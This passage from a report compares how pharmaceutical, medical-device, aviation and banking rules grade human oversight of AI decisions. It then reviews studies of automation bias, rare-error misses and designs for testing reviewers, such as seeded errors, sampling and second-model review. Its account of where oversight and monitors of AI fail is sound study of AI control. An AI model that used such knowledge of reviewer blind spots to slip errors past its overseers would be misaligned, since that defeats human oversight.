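| Assigning an out-of-specification investigation | FDA guidance gives the supervisor the first assessment but leaves later assignments partly open | Good, once someone has secured the test solutions | Indirect: the batch stays in quarantine | Usually low, but higher for a new test method | Veto window, with the assignment taking effect at once |
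| Releasing the batch | The quality unit must approve, and in the EU a Qualified Person must certify | Poor: a recall cannot retrieve tablets that patients have taken | Direct: few controls remain after release | Depends on what is in the file | Human approval, or a person decides if the file contains an unfamiliar deviation |

For batch release, the law rules out the three lowest levels before anyone considers the other factors. Novelty can then raise the level. If the file contains a kind of deviation the firm has never seen, the reviewer should work from the original documents and reach her own conclusion before she sees the AI's recommendation.

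The law leaves more choice for deviations, so oversight can depend on the label. A wrong "major" label wastes some of an investigator's time, so it can take effect at once and a specialist can lower it the next day. A wrong "minor" label can release the hold on a dryer before anyone has taken a sample from it, so a specialist must approve that label before it takes effect.

These levels assume the narrower reading of the FDA's warning to Purolea. On the literal reading, an agent would need human approval for all four decisions in the United States. The firm could still automate the suitability test with ordinary software that compares measurements with fixed limits.

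Two reasonable assessors could disagree about part of the table. Suppose 300 of the factory's 1,000 yearly deviations are short overruns on the dryer, and a manager proposes letting the AI label any overrun of less than an hour "minor" without approval. One assessor agrees and chooses exception handling. She reasons that the limit is a fixed number and that the laboratory's dissolution test would probably reveal any harm, because overdrying affects the whole batch.

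Her colleague wants to keep human approval because he worries that overdried tablets might pass the dissolution test at release but dissolve too slowly after a year on the shelf, when patients are already taking them. Both assessors have the same information, but on a three-point scale she might score the effect on quality as 1 and he might score it as 3. Averaging the scores to 2 would hide their disagreement about whether the dissolution test is an adequate later control, which they need to resolve.

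A stability study, which tests stored tablets at intervals, could answer the question. Until then, approving 300 overruns a year at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours. That is a modest amount of time to spend if the tablets are an anticoagulant. If they are an antacid, the firm could reasonably let the AI label the short overruns while waiting for the results.

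## How medical devices, aviation and banking grade oversight

Other regulated industries also match human involvement to risk, but their rules address different dangers. A device maker has to manage updates to products that hospitals already use, while a pilot may have only seconds to correct a machine. A bank makes the same few kinds of decision about thousands of customers. The rules in these industries use some of the same four factors, but often apply them to something other than individual decisions.

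### Updating a medical device

Medical device makers run their quality systems under ISO 13485, an international standard that US device rules incorporate. The standard requires a firm to validate the software in its quality system for its intended use, and again when the software changes (Suzuki, 2026, *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*). The effort should be proportionate to the risk, as FDA guidance on computer software assurance also recommends. A program that decides which infusion pumps pass inspection therefore needs more testing than one that books training courses. These rules base the amount of evidence required for the software on its risk, but leave the firm to decide whether a person approves each output.

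For AI inside the device itself, US makers can use a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises the plan as part of the original marketing application, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). A plan consists of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

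Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model once a year on scans from new hospitals, and to release a new version only if it finds at least 92 per cent of the tumours in 2,000 scans that the developers have never used. The impact assessment would cover the risk that a version improves on new scanners but gets worse on old ones. Software that also looked for broken ribs would be outside the plan and would probably need a new application.

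Under the plan, the company can change the model on its own within agreed limits, and changes outside them go to the regulator. This resembles exception handling, but applied to versions of the model instead of its outputs. The plan does not determine whether a radiologist has to look at every scan.

### Asking the same question twice

A maker that compares two versions of a model needs to know how much a model's answers vary when the model and its input stay the same. Suzuki measured this in October 2026 for language models that assess device documents. An expert would define a requirement, such as a minimum number of measurements in a study. The model would then label the requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence, and the expert would make the final judgement.

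Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two commercial services, for a total of 14 combinations. Each combination received the same 70 prompts, built from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters. Suzuki sent each prompt five times on each of two consecutive days, with the randomness setting at zero where the service allowed it.

All 14 combinations gave differing responses to at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. The table shows some results from the first day of testing. Each number is how many of the 70 prompts produced a difference across the five runs.

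| Model and service | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

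Claude Opus 5.5 was used to check whether a study had used at least two meters and taken at least 10 measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, it returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two definite answers cited different studies in the same document. An expert who approved either one might have seen the opposite answer, with different evidence, in another run that day.

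The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 cover the same model version and settings. A firm that records only the model's name in its validation file has not identified what it tested. Testing on only one day can also mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels, depending on the service, changed on the second day.

This variation makes updates harder to judge. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 through the Claude API gave different labels about 8 per cent of the time. At that rate, a firm that reran 3,000 stored cases after an update would find about 240 changed labels even if the update had no effect. Staff could not separate those from the update's real effects without running each case several times.

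Suzuki's own system avoided the problem by running an open model, Gemma 4, with software that stops other requests on the same server from affecting an answer. It assessed 776 pairs of devices and requirements and gave identical results when Suzuki interrupted it, changed the order of the work, or moved it to another machine with the same graphics processor. On a different type of graphics processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed. A firm that wants a deterministic language model therefore has to keep the hardware and server settings unchanged, as well as the model.

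The study's main limit is that Suzuki measured only whether answers repeat, without checking whether they are right. Suzuki's company also built the system that did best, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. Eight of the 14 commercial combinations rejected the zero-randomness setting and four ignored it, so some variation was likely, although customers would face the same variation. Five matching runs of one prompt are weak evidence of stability, since they rule out only a chance of change above 45 per cent per run.

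### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classes AI by how much authority people give it. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets out three levels, each with two parts. Its AI roadmap also has a Level 0, for AI that analyses information without direct contact with users or any link to a decision. The hypothetical examples here all concern an aircraft taxiing to the runway.

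| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Decides and acts | Highlights other aircraft in fog |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Decides and acts | Suggests a route, and the pilot steers |
| 2A | Cooperates, and can act by itself | Oversees it and can override it at any time | Steers along the pilot's route |
| 2B | Collaborates, and can act by itself | Oversees it and can override it at any time | Works out a new route with the pilot when a taxiway closes |
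| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely and can step in | Taxis while someone in a control room monitors it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Takes no part | Taxis unsupervised |

At Levels 1 and 2, the person remains accountable for the operation. EASA expects that accountability will need rethinking at Level 3, because the AI has full authority.

Level 2 resembles a veto window without a fixed length. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes a system from Issue 02 that the crew monitor and can override or disconnect. How long they have to step in depends on what is ahead. If an aircraft is moving at 10 metres a second and is 50 metres from a parked fuel truck, its pilot has five seconds to notice the danger, take over and brake. A manager with four hours to reassign an investigation also holds a veto, but has a much easier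 job. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) cautioned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that regulators ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

The AI level describes a system's authority, so EASA grades the danger of a failure on a second scale. For aircraft systems, this "assurance level" starts at A, the strictest, and determines how much evidence the developer needs. A system can rank low on one scale and high on the other. The tool that highlights aircraft in fog has no authority to act, but a pilot who can't see through the windscreen may depend on it completely.

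In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept AI parts trained on labelled examples only below levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. EASA's reason was that the methods of proof were immature. Draft Annex 22 handles this kind of novelty differently, by excluding whole types of model from critical uses.

EASA also has a test for when aviation organisations should qualify the AI tools they use in their own work, such as one that sorts maintenance records. Qualifying a tool means proving that it is fit for the job. An organisation may not have to do this if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If staff rely on the outputs in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk. The test resembles the earlier distinction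 between direct and indirect effects on quality, but full and independent verification is a stricter standard than someone approving the output.

None of this is binding yet. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 that adds Level 3 and further AI techniques, and it took comments until 12 August. It still called the document "proposed" at the September conference. Separately, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. These would prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

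mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of Issue 03, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system imitates a watchful human. The separate system could catch some failures faster than a person would, but it could miss a flaw that both systems share, and it is hard to call this arrangement human oversight. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI any operational authority.

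The mefby summary also describes a way to lower the burden of proof for AI systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall. An EASA board could reduce such a system's required assurance level by one step, but never where a failure would be among the most catastrophic. Issue 02 allowed no reductions for items within the AI parts of a system.

### Strategic functions in Thai banks

The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, released its AI guidelines for banks and payment providers on 12 September 2025, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025). *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) reports that the guidelines require human participation or oversight whenever a firm uses AI for a strategic function, such as approving credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals or transfers.

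It is unclear how binding the requirement is. Kang treats it as mandatory, and Mondaq's *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* uses "must" in summarising the June 2025 draft. But the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls the final document voluntary. A bank might reasonably follow the requirement either way, since the central bank also supervises banks.

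"Participation or oversight" could cover several levels of human involvement. For a large business loan, a credit officer could approve the AI's recommendation. A bank that handles a million transfers a day could not have staff approve each one, because at ten seconds each, one day's approvals would take almost 2,800 hours. It would have to let the AI clear ordinary transfers and send suspicious ones to staff.

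The list of functions also ignores reversibility. A bank can reconsider a loan that an AI wrongly refused, though the customer may have lost a house in the meantime. If an AI approves a payment to a fraudster, the money may be gone within minutes. Both decisions count as "strategic", so the bank has to work out for itself which one a person should review beforehand.

International guidance is looser still. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, consulted on 12 practices for AI that it does not intend to become a binding standard, according to PYMNTS's *AI Oversight Enters a Crucial Summer of Deadlines*. The board also asked whether the practices deal adequately with AI agents.

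### Grading AI-written code

Kang, who works at the technology company DoiT International, extends the Thai requirement from a bank's decisions to the software behind them. If an AI agent rewrites the program that approves loans, one mistake can affect every later application, much as an error in a master production record can recur in every batch. Kang therefore proposes grading each coding task by four properties:

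- regulatory impact, which is strategic or non-strategic
- customer proximity, which is direct, indirect or internal
- reversibility, which is full, partial or absent
- data sensitivity, which depends on whether the data are personal, business or public.

A program applies a list of rules in order and stops at the first match. Strategic code goes to Tier 1. Code that customers use directly goes to Tier 2, as does code that affects them indirectly if it involves personal data or an irreversible change. If confidence in the program's ratings is low, the task goes to Tier 1. A task that strategic code depends on goes to Tier 1 if the link is direct and Tier 2 if it is more distant. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

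| Tier | Example | Human role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving credit | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves its release | Reviewer's name, times, reasons and changes, with a signed authorisation |
| 2 | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app | Approves the release | The agent's trace, test results and signed approval |
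| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Handles exceptions after release | Automatic logs and monitoring records |

Kang calls Tier 2 "human-over-the-loop", which sounds like monitoring but is human approval.

Kang claims that raising any risk factor can never reduce oversight, but the order of the rules contradicts this. Suppose an agent changes a shared component that links directly to the credit-approval code. If the component is internal, the program reaches the check for links and assigns Tier 1. If customers use the component directly, the program reaches the customer rule first and stops at Tier 2, which means less oversight despite the greater exposure to customers. The low-confidence rule has the same fault. Moving the link and low-confidence checks ahead of the customer rules would fix both problems.

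Irreversible changes to internal systems are another gap. A script that permanently deletes old internal logs could go to Tier 3 and run without approval, because reversibility counts only when customers are indirectly affected. Setting the tier by the riskiest factor would have kept the script out of Tier 3.

Kang estimates that, with the tiers in place, AI coding would keep 84 to 97 per cent of the speed it has without such controls, with a central estimate of 91 per cent. No bank has tested this. For the central estimate, Kang assumes that 70 per cent of the work falls in Tier 3 and keeps 98 per cent of its speed, 20 per cent falls in Tier 2 and keeps 85 per cent, and 10 per cent falls in Tier 1 and keeps 55 per cent. A team that works mainly on credit software might have 60 per cent of its tasks in Tier 1, 30 per cent in Tier 2 and 10 per cent in Tier 3. If each tier kept the share of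 speed Kang assumes, that team would keep about 68 per cent of its speed overall.

Under Kang's rules, a firm would need at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5 per cent and approval from its compliance staff to move work to a lower tier. Twenty clean releases are little evidence, because by the calculation used earlier for error-free records, they are compatible with a fault in about one release in seven. The limit on rejections could also reward reviewers who approve everything. Kang's rule for moving work back up is better, because a single anomaly, security incident or change in regulation triggers it immediately.

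### What each industry grades

| Scheme | What it grades | Which factors count | Who may lower the level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device change control plans | A change to a model | Effect on patients, and novelty of the model | The FDA, by authorising the plan | Results of the tests set in the plan |
| EASA's levels | A whole AI application | Effect on safety, and novelty of the technique; reversibility only through the power to override | EASA, when it accepts the application | Safety assessment, model tests, a workable human role and monitoring |
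| Bank of Thailand guidelines | A business function | Regulatory importance | Apparently the bank, within "participation or oversight" | Controls on data, model evaluation, explanations and cyber security |
| Kang's proposal | A single coding task | Regulatory consequences, effect on customers and, in part, reversibility | Compliance staff | 20 clean releases, no anomalies and few rejections |

The effect of a mistake matters in every scheme, though in the Thai guidelines it enters only through the choice of functions. The schemes differ most in how they treat reversibility. Only Kang rates it separately, and even in Kang's scheme it rarely changes the result.

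Kang's scheme comes closest to grading individual decisions. EASA grades the whole application, so an automatic taxiing system has the same AI level on an empty apron as when it crosses a busy runway. A scheme that graded each decision could require the pilot's approval only for the crossing. But the pilot might then lose track of which actions the system would take alone, and five seconds is too short to find out. With a fixed level, the pilot knows what to expect throughout the journey.

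Drug factories have more time, and different people often handle different decisions, so they can vary the level of oversight with less risk of confusion. A factory could test the whole chain of decisions to catch errors that pass from one to the next, as EASA can by assessing a whole application. Staff could plant a serious deviation in a mock batch file, run the file through all four batch decisions, and see whether anyone stops the release.

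## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Every level of oversight depends on someone noticing when the AI is wrong, whether before a decision takes effect, during a veto window, or in a later review of many results together. Experiments in medicine and other fields suggest that people often miss such errors, especially when they have come to trust the AI. Planting a serious deviation in a mock batch file tests whether the reviewers catch it, as well as whether the software does.

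### What a reviewer needs

To stop an error, a reviewer needs information that would reveal it, the competence to recognise it, enough time to look, and the authority to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a signature on every record is very weak evidence of that.

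If the AI labels the dryer deviation "minor", the specialist needs four things to check the label properly. These are the dryer's history, some knowledge of what overdrying does to tablets, perhaps ten minutes, and the power to reject the label without asking the production manager. If one is missing, the others can't make up for it. At Purolea, for example, nobody knew enough about GMP to notice that the AI had never mentioned validation.

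Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many. A firm needs both. For example, staff at a packaging site had to compare many results to see that the deviation tool was underrating events.

### Trusting wrong advice

Automation bias can cause even a reviewer who meets all four conditions to miss AI errors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

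| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

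Doctors given unaltered AI advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on some cases averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Both averages include three cases in which the groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

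NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, though they were free to ignore it. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap between its groups could come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study that addresses this problem by comparing 223 health professionals with their own baseline. Their accuracy fell significantly below it when the AI was wrong.

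The same paper reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and that explanations don't consistently help. Sometimes an explanation makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. A firm should therefore be wary of software that puts a fluent paragraph of reasoning beside the label "minor". A link to the relevant line of the dryer's log would give the specialist something she could check.

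### Missing rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous, first practising with feedback and then working without it. One group sorted 12 blocks of 80 images in which only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, and the researchers told them so. On average, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells. Across the experiments, people missed a smaller share of cancerous cells when they were more common, but raised more false alarms.

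Ten per cent is a high rate for real inspection work. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, fewer than 1 per cent of cases contain what the searcher is looking for, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that when targets are rare, people can become either too relaxed or too quick to see one, and that the direction can depend on whether they learn after each answer if they were right. Reviewers in a factory may learn of a missed error months later or never, so a firm can't assume it knows which of these errors its reviewers will tend towards.

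### Workload and lost skill

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies of older automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide limited attention. People were especially likely to skip independent checks when they were under cognitive load. The summary gives no figure for how many more errors a busy reviewer misses. A firm could measure this by planting the same kinds of error on days with 20 reports and days with 60, then comparing how many its reviewers miss.

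The evidence on lost skill is also indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research that links long use of AI with weaker critical thinking and less practice at spotting abnormal cases, including an early finding that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. This does not establish that a quality specialist will overlook a torn glove. A more useful test would have specialists classify two similar sets of old deviations without AI, one before the firm introduces the tool and the other a year later.

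### From clinics to factories

A factory shouldn't use the percentages from these experiments directly in its risk assessment. A student sorting cells has little at stake, while a factory specialist signs decisions that an inspector may examine. The specialist can also phone the operator or request another test, which a doctor reading a written case can't do.

Other differences make the specialist's job harder. The planted advice was wrong for 30 per cent of the later mammograms and for half of the cases seen by the doctors who were given flawed advice. A tool that a factory keeps using should be wrong much less often, so its reviewers have less reason to be suspicious. The radiologists saw only 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one, whereas a specialist may have seen hundreds.

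The cell experiment is probably the closest match for vial inspection, since both involve looking for a rare visible fault. The ChatGPT trial is closer to approving the class assigned to a deviation, where a person reads a description and a machine has already proposed an answer. Reviewers in both jobs probably tend to miss errors too, but only a test in the factory can show how strong that tendency is.

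### AI-drafted summaries for regulators

*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) examines AI drafting of the laboratory and animal study summaries that drug companies include in their applications to test a new drug in people in the United States. The drug company Takeda and Weave, which sells software for writing these applications, used Weave's AutoIND tool to draft the summaries for two applications that the FDA had already cleared. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now old.

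An engineer and a regulatory writer first adjusted the tool's instructions using five reports from each application, and they left those reports out of the quality assessment. A regulatory writer with at least six years' experience then scored the drafts from 0 to 3 on many criteria.

| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Source reports | 61 (18,870 pages) | 58 (11,425 pages) |
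| AI drafting time, measured | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Manual drafting time, estimated | About 100 hours | About 100 hours |
| Overall quality score | 69.58% | 77.85% |
| Completeness of the toxicology summary | 32% | 59% |
| Emphasis in the toxicology summary | 6.7% | 37% |

The headline saving of 97 per cent comes from comparing measured machine time with writers' estimates, and it excludes the time people would need to correct the drafts. If corrections took 40 hours, the saving on the first application would fall to about 56 per cent. A person's first draft needs editing too, so a fair comparison would time both methods from start to finished document.

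The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones, yet 35 per cent of the summaries lacked essential details of a study's design. Factual accuracy scored above 89 per cent throughout, but the errors included an onset time of 11 hours instead of 7 and a measurement reported as having increased when it had decreased. An editor could find a wrong number by checking it against the source, but she would notice a missing result only if she knew the source well enough to expect it.

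Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, but this is hard to reconcile with their own definition. They defined a critical error as one likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance. Their two examples were omitting a mandatory analysis of the doses given to the animals and wrongly attributing a "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose that causes no detectable harm. The drafts omitted the dose analysis every time it was required. The drafts also assigned no-effect levels to test-tube studies, which the assessors considered inappropriate.

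Weave and Takeda paid for the study. Every author works for one of the two companies and owns shares in it, except a consultant who did the expert analysis and owns shares in neither. Only one assessor scored the drafts, and nobody planted known errors in them, so the study can't show how many mistakes a reviewer would have missed.

### Fewer errors, weaker review

Better models will make fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. In a hypothetical example, a firm has people review 10,000 AI outputs, spending two minutes on each, and then replaces the model with a better one.

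| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 60 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| Errors that pass | 40 | 7 |
| Review time per error caught | 5.6 hours | 111 hours |

Reviewers now catch half the share of errors they used to, but the number they miss has fallen from 40 to 7. The new model makes only 10 errors, so even without review, fewer would get through than before. The improvement in the model matters far more here than the decline in the reviewers.

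Whether the firm should keep reviewing every output depends on what the three caught errors would have cost. At 100,000 each, reviewers save 900 for every hour they work. At 1,000 each, they save 9, and the firm should use their time elsewhere. The seven new errors could also be worse than the old 40 if most of the 40 were misfiled reports and all seven concern sterile injections.

The firm could misjudge its progress if it relied on the number of corrections. Corrections fall from 60 to 3, a twentyfold drop, while the model's real error rate falls only tenfold. Corrections could also fall this much without any improvement in the model if reviewers stopped reading.

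The firm may also use a better model more. With the new model, 42 errors would get through at 60,000 outputs, slightly more than got through with the old one at 10,000. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the volume of AI output, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

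### Two arguments against relying on reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make people worse at overseeing them. They describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often during a task that its user stops paying attention to the requests. The agent also produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. Its proposal usually arrives before the user has formed a view, which makes the user more likely to agree. The user also gets less practice at the work itself. If developers then train the next model on careless approvals, it may learn that the mistakes were acceptable.

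*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, many of them about programmers. One found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, a controlled study, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

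Mitchell and colleagues still want human oversight. They ask developers to build in pauses and screens that help people follow what an agent is doing, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. A drug factory could also reduce approval requests by having the agent ask only before irreversible steps.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) object to human review of general-purpose AI, meaning models that attempt almost any task someone can describe. Their paper uses British policing as its case and has not yet been peer reviewed. They start with older, narrow tools, such as face matching. Each of these tools has a defined task and known right answers, so its developers can measure its error rate, and an officer can distinguish its contribution from her own judgement.

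A general-purpose model might instead write an analysis of a case. Every sentence could be true and the analysis could still mislead, because the model left out some evidence or gave it too little weight. There is often no agreed standard for a correct analysis, and fluent writing makes a bad one persuasive. To judge the analysis, the officer would need to repeat the work the model did, and the tool would then save her little or no time. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence that they can do so responsibly.

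The argument applies well to the half-page summary of a 12-page deviation file, where omissions are hard to see. It is less convincing when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A specialist can quickly confirm that three earlier deviations involve the same dryer, although finding them herself might have taken an hour. Confirming those three still wouldn't tell her whether the AI had missed a fourth.

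A firm could therefore limit general-purpose models to tasks whose answers staff can check, but checks can miss problems. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

### Review designs to test

A firm can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch and try to raise that number, so it doesn't have to decide whether these arguments hold in general.

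The specialist could record her own classification before the software displays the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI more often when they see its decision before making their own. That supports the design but doesn't show how well it works on deviation reports. To test it, the firm could mix 200 wrong labels into a larger set of mock reports and have reviewers judge half of them before seeing the label. If they caught 75 of 100 errors that way and 60 of 100 the usual way, the gain would be 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28. The specialist would have to classify every case herself, so the AI would save her less time.

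Seeded errors, which a firm plants among real cases, have better experimental support. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. When the researchers added screens that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found 75.6 per cent of the real targets, up from 68.0 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms.

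In another of their experiments, with 160 students, seeding one letter didn't help students find a different letter that was never seeded. A firm that plants only wrong dates in its batch records shouldn't expect reviewers to get better at noticing missing test results. The benefit also seems to come from making targets feel more common, which requires many planted errors when real ones are very rare. If 10 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, the firm would have to plant 1,100 errors to bring the rate up to 10 per cent. A few dozen would be enough to measure how well reviewers catch errors, though perhaps not to help them catch more.

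Seeding reviewers' work with cases whose answers are known can also make them too suspicious. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users label medical images for prizes. One image in three had a known answer, and users got feedback on it. Among the remaining images, 20 per cent of cells were cancerous. When the known images had the same rate, users missed around 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells. Raising the rate among the known images to 50 per cent reduced misses but increased false alarms.

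Epping and colleagues also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no, then used the known images to correct each user's bias. The correction is

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the user's estimate, f is the corrected one, and the known images determine α and β. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, an estimate of 30 per cent becomes about 56 per cent, and a "probably not" becomes a "probably". When the known images had the 20 per cent rate, the researchers corrected individual estimates, averaged nine of them and corrected the average. The result missed only about 9 per cent of cancerous cells, with about 3 per cent false alarms. A factory rarely has nine people to review one deviation, so it could copy the use of known cases more easily than the averaging.

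Appeals to conscience look less promising. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) found that signing a pledge helped people search for letters but not for cancers in mammograms. A checkbox on the approval screen labelled "I have reviewed this report" may therefore do little for accuracy. They also found that falsely telling people they had missed cancers reduced misses but raised false alarms. A firm that misled its reviewers this way would probably lose their trust.

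A drug factory that plants errors to test its reviewers must never let one reach a real batch record. It could put the errors in copies that look like ordinary work and have the software remove them as soon as the reviewer answers.

Sampling gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. In the earlier example, reviewing all 10,000 outputs takes 333 hours, while reviewing 500 of them for 20 minutes each takes half as long. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the sample is 99 per cent likely to include at least one error, but at 0.1 per cent the chance is only 39 per cent. Sampling would therefore probably reveal that a good model had become much worse, but it would stop few individual errors. It suits decisions that the firm can reverse. Staff should compare the results by site and product to find errors like those at the packaging site.

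Adding a second reviewer may not help, as Becker and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier studies of two people searching for rare targets. The outcome also depends on how a firm combines the reviewers' answers. If three people each have a chance p of catching an error, independently of one another, the chance that a majority catches it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At 60 per cent each, the majority catches 65 per cent of errors. At 40 per cent each, it catches only 35 per cent, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Epping and colleagues found that among the students who missed more than half of the cancerous cells, a majority of seven also missed more than a typical individual.

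If any one of three reviewers could stop a decision, and each independently caught 40 per cent of errors, together they would catch 78 per cent. But if each also objected to 5 per cent of correct outputs, they would stop about 14 per cent of those. Reviewers with the same training and the same incomplete summary will tend to miss the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

The second reviewer could be another AI model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced code and analyses with planted errors, and models from other companies reviewed them. Even the combined reviews identified only 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, and they included some false alarms. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors, so the true share may differ. A firm could use a second model to flag possible errors for a person, but it shouldn't treat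 work as approved just because the model raised no objections.

None of these designs works if reviewers have too many cases. If a specialist has time to review 42 reports a day and the AI sends her 60, a limit on volume would hold back 18, and the firm would need to decide which reports can wait. *Flow-by-Flow* argues for such limits because greater accuracy doesn't remove the work that follows each accepted output, and handing the checking to another AI only creates more output for someone to check. The argument is sound, but a firm would need its own data to set the limit.

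### Reviewers as a manual process

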